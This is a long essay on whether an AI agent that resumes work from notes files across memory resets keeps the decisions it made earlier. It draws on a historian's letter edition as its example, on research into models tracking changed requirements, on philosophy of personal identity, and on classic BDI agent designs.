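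If the week-six session receives both the spelling note and the tired reader's complaint, it might write in its reasoning, "An earlier session chose the original spelling, but is that still best?", and compare the two. It has then reopened the question with the note as one consideration among several, so step 3 describes it correctly. Or it might mention the complaint to the historian and go on to letter 201, as Bratman expects of a planner with a reasonable habit of reconsideration. Step 3 is therefore true of some sessions and false of others, and a researcher could find out which by supplying the note together with a weak reason against it.

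Following a note by default still differs in one way from not reconsidering an intention. A person keeps her intention without doing anything, but an AI system has to take it up from the note at the start of every session, and it can fail to do so.

But a person's intentions also have to start guiding her again every morning. While the historian is asleep, she still intends to publish the letters, although she is not deliberating about them or even aware of them, and nobody would say she makes a new decision when she wakes up. Clark and Chalmers point out that nobody thinks Inga's beliefs disappear while she sleeps. In their view, what counts is whether the information is available when she needs it. By this standard, the gap between two sessions is not an obstacle in itself, because the note is available when it is needed in the next session, even though nothing computes during the gap.

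The comparison is imperfect because the sleeper's memory and her readiness to act on it belong to one brain, while the file, the model and the scaffold are separate. Somebody could replace the model or stop loading the file overnight. This makes the agent's arrangement more fragile and raises the question of whether the session that reads the note is the same agent as the one that wrote it. But these differences do not show that the session must deliberate before it can follow the note.

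Broome's requirement suggests that, by default, the decision should stand unless the session deliberately repudiates it. Ferrero objects that Broome explains this persistence by a causal tendency to carry out intentions, so a decision might work like a fuse after all. That objection would apply to a program that automatically rejects modern spelling. It has much less force against a note, because a session that understands the note and types "publick" when it could have repudiated the note is using its judgement at the time, in whatever sense a language model has any.

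The argument against records correctly implies that a note alone is not an intention, since a note that nobody reads doesn't settle what anyone will do. But a note can function as a retained intention when its reader reliably finds it, follows it by default and resists reopening the decision, and Bratman's theory identifies intentions by their function.

### Remembering at the right time

Otto can look up a belief in his notebook when a question arises, such as where the museum is. But he often needs to remember an intention when no question has prompted him. If he writes "See the exhibition on Thursday", the note won't help on Thursday unless something makes him open the notebook. Similarly, an AI system that starts letter 201 in a new session, with the scanned page in its context, may have no reason to check whether anyone has already settled the spelling.

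Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out a planned action in the future. *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* explains that it has two components: the prospective component is remembering that there is something to do at a given time, and the retrospective component is remembering what it is. Either can fail without the other. Someone may stop at the door, sure that she meant to take something but unable to remember what. Or she may be able to describe her plan to buy a book if asked, yet still walk past the bookstore. An ordinary notes file supplies the retrospective component but does not ensure that an AI system remembers to act at the right time.

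External aids can supply both. *Episodic future thinking together with observational learning benefits prospective memory*, a study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, describes two earlier case reports. Google Calendar helped a patient with Alzheimer's disease carry out planned activities, and a smartwatch helped a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome. In both cases the reminder appeared as a message or a pop-up, so the patient did not have to remember to look for it.

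The patients had to keep using the aids indefinitely to keep the benefit. A critic of records could argue from this that the device did the remembering and the patient only followed its prompts. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Otto never stops needing his notebook either, just as Inga never stops needing her brain. Two single cases can't decide between these descriptions, because they show whether the patients did what they had planned, not what kind of state led them to do it. They do show that a person with a badly damaged memory can carry out plans when the prompt arrives at the right moment.

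The same study mentions that immediate feedback on failures helped severely amnesic patients with a habitual task, both right away and 24 hours later. So the patients retained something themselves, though they may not have been able to report it. A language model with fixed weights retains nothing from such feedback between sessions unless the scaffold stores it as text. In that respect, the agent depends on its records more completely than a person with amnesia does.

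Another technique is to tie the action to a cue. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, a review of help for stroke survivors, gives the example "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications". Saying this is supposed to link the two in the person's mind, so that seeing the toothbrush is enough to recall the tablets. A note can take the same form, such as "When starting a letter, use the writer's spelling", but writing it creates no link in the model's weights. The note works only if it is already in the context when the cue appears, so the agent needs to keep it where it will be read anyway, such as at the top of the template for each letter. A plan tied to a date, such as sending the press a sample in week eight, needs a scaffold that starts a session or reminds the agent on that date.

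### What a note has to contain

A reminder can be useless even if it arrives on time. *Memory and Commitment to Do*, a philosophical essay, discusses Leonard Shelby, the main character in Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and leaves notes for himself. When he reads "Find him and kill him", he can't know whether this is his current intention, one he has already carried out, an order for someone else, or shorthand for some fact. The essay compares reading the note to finding an alien message in a bottle.

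This seems to support step 2, because Shelby doesn't even learn that somebody decided something. But much of his trouble comes from what he left out. If he had added who was to act, when he decided and whether the matter was still open, he would at least know what kind of message it was. "Spelling: original" has the same defect. An AI in a new session could read it as a decision, a suggestion or a description of the scanned pages.

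Here is a poor note about the spelling beside a good one.

| What the session needs | Poor note | Good note |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Spelling: original | Print the letters in the writers' own spelling. The historian and the agent agreed on this in week one. In force. |
| Its scope | Nothing | Covers the letters and quotations from them. If a writer uses a modern form, copy it. Our introduction, footnotes and index headings use modern spelling. |
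| The reasons | Nothing | Old spelling preserves evidence of speech, and modern spelling would bring more readers. We found these equally good and chose one so that the glossary and index could begin. |
| What would justify reopening it | Nothing | Ask the historian if the press refuses old spelling, or if a change would clearly save more work than it causes. That some readers find it tiring is not enough. |
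| What will bring it to attention | Nothing | Load before each letter and before any choice of software. Copy word for word into every summary. |

A session can use the scope to decide how to handle cases that the week-one discussion may not have covered. Without it, one session might wrongly change the modern postscript to letter 150 into old spelling, and another might write the introduction in the style of the letters. The scope also determines which options the decision rules out. A program that modernises all the text it processes is unsuitable for the letters, but the historian could use it on her own footnotes.

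Recording the reasons is riskier, because a session that reads that the two spellings were equally good may conclude that it is free to choose again. But without the reasons, it can't judge new information. For instance, it wouldn't know whether the partners had already considered a linguist's interest in the old spellings. The line about the glossary and the index addresses this risk by explaining why the choice had to last even though the spellings were equally good.

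The conditions for reopening serve as a written habit of reconsideration, which a new session can't form for itself because it has no experience of the project. They can't cover every case, so doubtful ones go to the historian. The final line's instruction to load the note works only if the scaffold is already set up to load it. Otherwise, the new session won't see the instruction.

Few decisions need a full note. An edition of 400 letters involves hundreds of small choices, and full notes on all of them would take up too much of the context window and make the important ones hard to find. The rule for marking an illegible word needs one line and perhaps an example. A full note is worth writing when a new session could not work out the decision from the finished letters, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. Both are true of the rule against writing to the family without permission.

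### When a summary rewords the decision

A note on a disk stays the same until somebody changes it, but human memory can change on its own. *Beyond Deliberation*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that intentions also change while people are not thinking about them. Its example is an agent who decides on a career and never reconsiders. Months later the plan no longer motivates her, because her disappointments have become more salient and the future she imagined less appealing.

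The abstract describes several processes that could do this while she is at rest. The brain replays experiences and updates the value it attaches to an outcome, while a memory's emotional tone changes and its content becomes more abstract. These changes build up gradually, without leading to any conclusion she would recognise as her own. Under this proposal, she deliberates only when a signal, such as a conflict or a bad feeling, becomes strong enough. The theory is based on general memory research rather than an experiment on intentions, but one of its points applies directly to agents.

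Someone who intends to take a particular job normally drops incompatible options before considering how good they are. Suppose her memory of the plan becomes more abstract, so that she now intends only to have a certain kind of career. Her intention then no longer rules out a similar job elsewhere, even though she values that job no more than before.

Summaries can change the meaning of the spelling decision within a few weeks. "Print the letters in the writers' own spelling" might become "preserve the historical character of the letters". A session that receives only the second version could follow it and still use software that modernises the spelling but keeps the old punctuation and capitals. Someone checking the summary might even conclude that it had kept the decision. Rewording can also widen a decision. If the summary says "use old spelling throughout the edition", the agent might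 put the historian's introduction into old spelling too.

The abstract distinguishes between changing an intention and changing what surrounds it, such as the reasons behind it. A summary that keeps the exact rule but drops the reasons changes what surrounds the intention. This doesn't alter letter 201, but it may affect what happens when the next complaint arrives.

A person whose plan has changed may notice that it conflicts with something else she remembers, which can prompt her to reconsider. An agent session that has only the latest summary has nothing to compare it with. But the agent's rewording happens at definite moments and leaves text behind. If the scaffold keeps the original note and copies it word for word, the historian can compare it with a summary to see what has changed, which she cannot do with her own memory.

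### When the record is out of date

An exact copy of a note is no help if the decision has changed. Suppose that in week seven the press announces that it will print only modern spelling, and the partners agree to switch. The agent adds a line to the end of the file but leaves the old note at the top. When a person changes her mind, the new intention normally replaces the old one, but both notes stay in the file until somebody removes one. A session with a strong habit of following notes may then carry out a decision that its partners have withdrawn.

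Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied how models handle such changes within one conversation. They took tasks that already had scoring methods, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, and turned each into a dialogue in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. They kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the score. At the end, the user asked for the answer without restating which requirements still applied.

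All eight models did much worse than when they received the final version of the task in a single message. For some of the models, the table shows what share of 125 tasks each one solved completely.

| Model | Final task in one message | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 19% |

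Longer conversations were not the main cause. The average score, which gives partial credit, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a control with equally many turns but no changes, and 0.469 for the matching dialogues with changes. But the control stated the whole task in its first message, whereas in the other dialogues the models had to put it together from many, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from old requirements. Zhang and colleagues found that in failures involving a withdrawn requirement, the models had often correctly left it out and must have gone wrong elsewhere. In tool-use tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place.

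Shortening the history didn't reliably help. With one Qwen model, the average score was 0.367 on the full dialogue, 0.354 with a rolling summary and 0.392 with a form of compaction. A summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, and the model then has to work out which one applies. A separate program that maintained a list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467. However, the researchers could not show that the list was better than an ordinary recap made with the same number of model calls and amount of text.

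With a perfectly accurate list, the model's score rose to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. The old dialogue was in the context alongside the list, so even a correct statement of the current decision may not fully protect an agent that can also see how the decision was reached.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may also keep conclusions it drew from a requirement after the requirement is withdrawn, and that these conclusions can look sensible on their own. For example, the edition's index would still send readers from "public" to "publick", a spelling the edition no longer uses. Zhang and colleagues' program removes such conclusions along with the requirement. The historian's note could list the work that depends on the spelling, so that whoever changes the decision knows what else to change.

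These were single conversations, but a session that opens an old file may have no dialogue from which to reconstruct the order of events, so if a note is undated, the session cannot tell the current decision from the old one. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies of stored memory that come closer to this situation. Uddin and colleagues built a test that penalises agents for using memories that are no longer valid, and Patel trained agents to prefer current values to superseded ones.

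The historian's safest course is to have the agent replace the spelling note when the decision changes, instead of adding to it. The new note should still mention the old decision, because a later session might otherwise rediscover the case for old spelling and reopen a question that the press has closed. One sentence is enough: "We used old spelling until week seven, when the press refused it." The full earlier version can go into an archive that the scaffold does not load. The agent should also update the file when it finishes a task. If it sends the press a sample but leaves "Send the press a sample" in the file, the next session may send another.

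## Whether the agent that resumes is the one that decided

Suppose the session that starts at letter 201 reads the note about spelling, follows it and tells the historian, "I'll keep to what we agreed." A person's intention is ordinarily about what she herself will do. If the agent now working is not the one that agreed in week one, it is at best a successor faithfully carrying out another agent's decision.

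An AI system's use of the word "I" doesn't settle whether the agent that resumes is the one that decided. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan lists several things a chatbot's "I" might refer to, including the trained model, the computing process that produced the word, all the copies of the model running at that moment, and the model together with the saved state of one conversation. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds that "I" may refer to a session or a service without anyone having the states that the sentence reports. The paper uses the term "deictic laundering" for the slide from "I" referring to something to someone having those states.

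### What could have the intention

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the thing people talk to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system has a mind. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs by this definition, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the notion applies too easily to tell us much about language models. But it lets us ask which thing has the intention without first deciding whether models have minds.

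The simplest candidate is the weights, which can be the same in week one and week six. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly because it is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation. The lack of change is enough to rule out the weights here, because they were the same before and after the agent agreed to the original spelling. If they had the intention afterwards, they had it before. The same weights also serve many other users, some of whom may be preparing editions in modern spelling.

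A particular computer is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message and another in Texas the next, and each machine handles many conversations at once. A more promising candidate is the session, meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. Jonathan Birch objects that nothing lasts even for one conversation. He compares a chatbot to a surgery where patients see a different doctor at every appointment. Even if each doctor receives a full transcript of the earlier appointments, the patient doesn't have the same doctor.

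Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than a transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, because the model keeps using the numbers it stored for earlier tokens. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers for each of 100 tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Such links carry the plan to end a line with "rabbit". This is a good answer to Birch, but the amount of data is less impressive than it looks, because the same model can rebuild all of it from the text. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the model usually does this when a conversation moves to another server.

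It is therefore reasonable to say that a session has an intention when the intention lasts only an afternoon. But the week-six session starts from the notes, not the transcript, so the model does not rebuild the earlier state. If only a session can have an intention, no intention lasts from letter 200 to letter 201.

Chalmers prefers a longer-lived candidate, which he calls a thread. A thread is a series of model runs in which each run receives the previous run's conversational history as its context. By this definition, a session that receives only a notes file does not continue the thread. One can relax the definition to a series of sessions linked by a record, but then one must specify how much the record has to pass on.

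Congdon thinks threads are too coarse a unit. A programmer could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and he expects the result would still be coherent, though he hasn't tested this. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. The example seems to support the opposite conclusion. If the alternating system kept to the original spelling for 200 letters, "it intends to keep the original spelling" would usefully describe the whole system but not any single token.

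The last candidate is the character that the model presents, such as a patient and helpful assistant. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that such characters really have mental states, because attributing those states to them predicts their behaviour efficiently. Beckmann and Butlin give some evidence that characters have a basis inside the model. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious and asked it "who are you?" ten times. Each time, it answered that it was a "ghost in the machine". They then changed the stored numbers for the model's own earlier replies, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers one model.

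A character can explain why an agent is careful with old documents, but like the weights, it doesn't identify which agent made the agreement. Thousands of sessions may share the same character, and only one of them agreed with this historian about these letters. The series of sessions linked by a record is therefore the only candidate that both includes the agreement and lasts until week six.

### Memories, plans and overlapping chains

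John Locke thought that a person today is the same as some earlier person if her consciousness "can be extended backwards" to that person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, this is usually taken to mean that she remembers the earlier person's thoughts and experiences. Later philosophers in this tradition added connections besides memory. Parfit (1982) describes a view on which identity over time consists only in continuities of memory, character, intention and the like.

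Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish two relations that this view relies on. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if many direct ties hold between them. They are psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of connectedness link them, even when few direct ties remain. Suppose each week's session works from 100 decisions and passes on a random 80, to which the next session adds 20 of its own. Neighbouring sessions always share 80 decisions. After five handovers, the week-six session has only about 33 of the original 100, and the spelling decision may well not be among them. The sessions are still psychologically continuous, so by that standard the agent may have survived even if the intention was lost.

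Parfit also held that any cause of these ties is good enough. If a machine destroyed someone's body and built an exact replica on Mars, the replica would have what matters in survival. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* uses this against Birch. A new doctor who reads the old one's notes still differs from the old one in countless ways, whereas a model that receives the whole conversation has the same weights and the same input as before. This argument works well within one conversation but less well across a memory reset, because the notes a model resumes from are a small selection of what was in the earlier session's context.

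Bratman counts plans among the ties between an agent's earlier and later selves. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he says that people see themselves as agents who persist over time and who begin, develop and complete activities. Plans connect the stages of an activity in both directions. A plan for an index made in week one refers forward to the work in week eight, and the editor who does that work refers back to the spelling the plan assumed. According to a review of Bratman's essays, *Structures of Agency*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, intentions are central to Locke's kind of identity because they organise and coordinate what people do over time. This account suits an AI agent rather well, since its notes contain few experiences and many plans.

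In *Diachronic Agency*, Ferrero argues that people who plan need more than continuity; they also need an overview of the whole activity and have to sustain their motivation to continue it. An agent that starts a session with only the instruction "Transcribe letter 201 in the writer's spelling" continues the work without that overview. If it also receives the plan of the edition, it can see what the spelling is for and which later tasks depend on it.

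### Does the explanation go round in a circle?

It seems that the agent at letter 201 can only have kept its intention if it is the same agent that formed it in week one. But if persisting intentions are part of what makes an agent the same over time, then whether it is the same agent depends on whether intentions like this one have persisted, so neither question could be answered before the other.

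Describing the ties without assuming that the two sessions are the same agent avoids the circularity. The MIT notes include a description of this kind for regret. Person B stands in the required relation to something person A did if B seems to remember doing it, is sad about it and intends not to do it again, and if A's doing it caused these states in B "in the right way". This definition leaves open whether A and B are the same person.

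Decisions can be treated the same way. A later session inherits a decision if an earlier session made it, the later session treats the question as settled that way, and it does so because of the earlier decision, through a suitable route such as a note written at the time. The historian can check all three conditions by reading the logs and varying the notes file, before she considers whether the two sessions share enough ties to count as one agent.

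Inheriting one decision clearly doesn't make the resuming agent the one that decided, just as a substitute teacher who inherits a lesson plan doesn't become the regular teacher. The week-six session inherits far more, including the glossary, the half-built index and the unanswered question for the family.

The circularity would return for an intention that specifies who will act, such as "I will proofread every letter myself". An intention such as "The letters will appear in the writers' own spelling" avoids it because it doesn't mention who will type them.

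### The case that nothing persists

Perrier and Bennett think that no notes, however good, can make an agent last. They set conditions that anything must meet to count as an agent. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, its description must be free of contradictions, and it must stay the same over time. They divide this last condition into continuity and persistence. Continuity is sameness within one run, as when the agent that transcribes letter 12 in the afternoon is the one that agreed to the spelling that morning. Persistence is sameness across separate runs, as between week one and letter 201. It also requires that small disturbances, such as a reworded prompt, don't make the agent very different.

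They then build an agent up in stages. If a programmer calls a bare model repeatedly without passing on any text, each call leaves only a question and an answer, which is too little to identify any agent. Adding the conversation makes the replies more consistent, but a small change in wording can still produce a very different reply. An external memory is, in their view, "just another form of context", which the model may contradict. Tools leave a log of actions that an observer can follow, but the same instruction may lead to a different action next time. Planning software records the state of the work as text, and one contradictory token in it could undo the plan. They conclude that such agents remain "ontologically stateless" even with these additions.

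Perrier and Bennett also consider the objection that weights already preserve information much as memory does. They answer that researchers can't say exactly where in a model a memory resides, and that what the model retrieves may be wrong. They suspect the instability comes with versatility, because a more rigid system would be easier to identify but could do less.

The best reply is that they look for the state in the wrong place. Let *f* be the model together with its software, *m* the record and *x* the new input. In each session the system produces a reply *y* and an updated record *m′*:

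(*y*, *m′*) = *f*(*m*, *x*).

The function *f* never changes, but the next reply depends on *m′* and therefore on what happened earlier. So the system as a whole has state, just as a laptop does even though its adding circuits don't store past sums.

This reply also holds when the decision was made by chance. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes someone who writes down five things she might do, gives each a probability, picks one by random draw and commits herself to the result. If the result is a walk, nobody thinks that a different person takes it. Likewise, if the agent chose at random between two equally good spellings and recorded its choice, a later session can follow it without drawing again.

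Perrier and Bennett's examples also support the opposing view. They accept that a corporation persists because legal practices are reliable, and it is hard to see why a reliable scaffold couldn't do the same for an agent. They could answer that a language model may read the record and ignore it. That is true, but persistence then depends on how often this happens, and they recommend measuring persistence. An agent that kept 99 of its 100 recorded decisions through every reset would persist to a large degree, even with frozen weights.

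Their argument is stronger on identifiability. They point out that two agents can run on one model and share part of a memory store, and that one agent can swap its store for another. The equation shows how a record gives a system state, but it doesn't determine how many agents there are when two sessions read the same *m*.

### Copies and replacements

Suppose the historian falls behind in week six and starts two sessions at once from the same notes, one for letters 201 to 300 and the other for letters 301 to 400. The notes have a rule for spelling but none for crossed-out words. One session decides to print those words and the other to omit them.

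In another version, the provider replaces the model behind the service in the middle of a session. The new model receives the whole transcript and presents the same character. In a third, the historian switches to another company's model, which has a noticeably different character and receives only the notes.

| Bearer of the intention | Two sessions decide differently | The provider replaces the model | Another company's model takes over |
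|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent has two incompatible intentions | A new agent | A new agent |
| Session | Two new agents disagree | A new agent, for Beckmann and Butlin | A new agent |
| Series linked by a record | One agent has divided into two | The same agent, as Chalmers thinks | The same agent, if the notes pass on enough |
| Character | One agent has two incompatible intentions | The same agent | A new agent |

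Beckmann and Butlin discuss a case like the two sessions. They consider a view that combines weights and character, on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in one model that produce a given character. On this view, two conversations with the same character might give one mind contradictory beliefs. They find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the difference in each case. The comparison is less convincing for intentions. The two sessions started from the same notes, and a random draw may explain the difference between them. A person who intended both to print the crossed-out words throughout the book and to omit them would violate Bratman's requirement that intentions be consistent. It is more sensible to describe the sessions as two editors who have made different decisions and need to discuss them.

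If the agent is a series of sessions, that series has now branched. Each new session has an equal claim to be the agent of week five, but they can't both be that agent, because they are not the same as each other. Parfit used cases like this to argue that identity is not what matters. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise his conclusion that a copy of me would not be me, though I would have as much reason for special concern about its future as about my own. A decision can likewise carry over without identity. Both sessions inherit the decision about the original spelling and can treat it as settled, but neither is bound by what the other has decided about crossed-out words.

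*The Artificial Self* argues that because AIs can be copied without their knowledge, they face different strategic considerations from humans even when they have the same goals. A session working on the edition may have a copy that is deciding the same question, which a human editor hardly ever has to worry about. That possibility gives the session a special reason to consult the historian, or a shared list of decisions, before it settles anything for the whole book.

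Beckmann and Butlin think that one mind ends and another begins when the provider replaces the model. The new model can't use the numbers the old one had stored, so it has to read the transcript and compute its own. If the replacement happened after the words "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit", which the old model had planned but not yet written. The new model can still follow the spelling agreement, because it is in the transcript, even if the new model counts as a different mind.

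The transcript doesn't preserve how readily the old model reconsidered its decisions. The old model may have tended to mention a reader's complaint and move on, while the new one may reopen the question at once. Menon and colleagues' investment experiments showed how differently models can behave when they take over the same history. Replacing the model can therefore leave a decision's content intact but make the decision much less stable. The risk is probably greater when another company's model takes over, because it has different training and the notes leave out most of the discussion that would help it judge new information.

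The historian might also go back to the first company in week seven. If the weights were the agent, the original agent would have returned after a week's absence, even though it could learn what happened in week six only by reading the notes, as a stranger would.

### Whether stability needs a single agent

The glossary is equally useful whichever row of the table is right. In Bratman's theory, stable intentions save people from deliberating again and let them coordinate. A decision about spelling can do both if whoever acts next treats it as settled, just as committees keep policies while their members change.

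Hinchman (2017), in *What On Earth Was I Thinking*, thinks usefulness cannot fully explain stability. He doubts Bratman's claim of a "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time, but he still bases stability on a norm by which a person constitutes herself. Even if he is right about people, a series of sessions may not need the same norm. At letter 201, an AI system can have a good reason to leave the spelling alone without regarding the week-one session as its earlier self.

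The next agent inherits a decision only if that decision is its reason for treating the matter as settled. If a new editor uses the original spelling only because the press has ordered her to, the book will be consistent, but the partners' decision no longer guides anyone. An agent can inherit a decision from another agent as well as from its earlier self.

The looser arrangement also requires that the spelling in later letters be up to the week-one agent, since a person can settle only what is in some way up to her. If later sessions rarely read the notes, the week-one agent can recommend a spelling for letter 201 but can't settle it. If they reliably read the notes and follow them unless something important changes, the week-one agent's decision settles the spelling, whether or not the later sessions are the same agent.

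Some commitments do depend on who acts. If the family had allowed only this agent to read the letters, another company's model could follow every editorial decision in the file and still have no permission to open letter 201. The historian would have to ask the family whether "this agent" meant the model, the service or the assistant they had talked to, and they might well never have considered the question.

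## Agents built to keep their plans

The historian could use software that holds the agent to the historian's chosen spelling, rather than rely on the model to stay consistent. Researchers designed planning agents along these lines in the late 1980s. These programs stored each intention as an item in memory, where it stayed until an instruction removed it. Intentions couldn't be lost in a summary, so the designers could concentrate on when an agent should reconsider them.

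### A filter with an override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned Bratman's theory into an outline for an artificial agent. It started from the fact that the world can change while an agent is thinking. Under decision theory, an agent should pick the best of its options, but working out which is best takes time. AI planners of the period were generally designed as if the world would not change until the plan was ready.

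In their design, the agent always has some partial plans, and two components propose options to it. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to carry out the existing plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options when something in the environment changes. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's plans. The agent weighs the options that fit against any competing ones, and normally never considers the rest.

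For example, once the historian's agent has decided to keep the original spelling, the means-end reasoner might propose two ways of indexing "publick", and the agent would compare them. Software that modernises spelling would fail the filter, so the agent would not consider its price or speed.

The filter saves effort only if running it takes much less computation than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for instance, checking only whether a proposed action overlaps in time with an intended one. They accept that a filter this simple may be "leaky" and let through some incompatible options, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones.

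A filter alone would make the agent far too rigid, so a filter override runs alongside it. The override is a set of conditions under which the agent will consider an incompatible option. When an option meets one of them, the agent weighs it against the existing plan, and may still decide to keep the plan. The override implements a habit of reconsideration in code. For the edition, one condition might be that an option would save more than 40 hours.

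Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plan triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a blank display and brings a new picture tube, expecting to replace the old one.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turning it up is much cheaper than a new tube, so caution pays |
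| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but comparing the two takes more time than it is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned and has gained nothing by thinking |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Rosie would have kept to the plan anyway, so boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a small gain that was worth the thought |
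| A slightly better spare, but comparing would hold up important work | No | Boldness pays, although Rosie installs the inferior tube |

No override can get all six cases right. If the designer makes Rosie more cautious to catch the easy gains, it will also waste more time on fruitless comparisons. The best setting depends on the job. When tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it could avoid using a new one, and when two tubes hardly differ, it should use the one it brought.

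They add in a footnote that a perfect override would be rather odd, because an agent that deliberated only when the result would be a worthwhile change could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option at once. They also suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, becoming harder to interrupt if it noticed it was deliberating fruitlessly and easier if it was missing opportunities.

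### When to drop a commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, asked when an agent should give up an intention altogether. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They represented the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent, and defined three commitment strategies.

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until | If the press refuses old spelling | If the partners no longer want an old-spelling edition |
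|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has fulfilled the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | It believes that, or no longer believes fulfilment is possible | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | It believes it has fulfilled the intention, or no longer has it as a goal | Drops it | Drops it |

An open-minded agent drops impossible intentions too, because in this theory an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. Leaving out the notation for branches, the single-minded rule is

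INTEND(φ) until [BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is still possible)],

where φ is what the agent intends to bring about.

All three agents would carry on with the old plan and miss the 8-hour saving discussed earlier, because the plan was still possible and the partners still wanted it. Bratman and colleagues' override could catch the saving. Rao and Georgeff don't claim their list is complete, and they mention mixed strategies, such as an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

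Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has fulfilled it. That belief could be false, so to prove that the agent really succeeds, they also have to assume that its beliefs are true.

Their result for single-minded agents also assumes that the agent does only what it intends and still holds its relevant beliefs after each action. They think this is reasonable in a world without surprises, where an agent "would not forget previously held beliefs". But even in such a world, a language-model agent can lose a relevant belief, because compaction can remove it between one letter and the next.

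*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) turns the theory into a program that runs in a loop. On each pass, the program lists the options raised by recent events, selects some and adds them to its stored intentions. It carries out an action if one is due, reads any new events, and then deletes the intentions it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil. Each intention is stored as a stack, with the overall plan at the bottom and the current subtask at the top. The program can suspend a stack until some condition holds and then resume it at the same subtask.

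Rao and Georgeff describe a system of this kind, OASIS, that was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several for the airport as a whole, up to 70 or 80 at a time. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept an order until all the aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. An agent following standard decision theory would instead set a new order after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still meet its slot.

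### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

Experiments can help determine how bold an agent should be. *Introducing the Tileworld* presented a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world, and researchers could adjust both the robot and the world. The paper's hypothesis was that the best way to manage deliberation depends on the environment.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld, in which an agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent followed a plan before reconsidering it. The boldest agents finished the whole plan before reconsidering, while the most cautious reconsidered at every opportunity.

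Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Performance also depended on how much information an agent had and how reliably its actions worked. Later experiments with a fuller Tileworld replicated the benefit of filtering, and the size of that benefit depended heavily on the environment.

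Suppose an agent is trying to reach a hole ten steps away, and each round of thinking takes as long as one step. If nothing changes, a bold agent, which thinks only once at the start, arrives after 11 units of time, while a cautious agent, which thinks before every step, takes 20. If the hole disappears just after the third step, the bold agent still walks all the way and wastes 11 units, but the cautious one finds out after 7 units, when it next stops to think.

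A bold agent should do well on the edition because the agent's environment changes slowly. The letters don't change, and news from the press or from readers is rare. By contrast, an agent that manages an inbox or a shop faces new information every hour.

Caution works better when thinking takes less computation, as it did in the edition, but faster computers don't always favour caution. If an agent both thinks and acts ten times faster, the world changes less while the agent carries out a plan, which favours boldness.

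All these simulated agents could rely on their stored plans. A bold agent in the Tileworld never misread its plan or failed to open it, so the experiments measured only the effects of reconsidering plans.

### How current agents pick up their work

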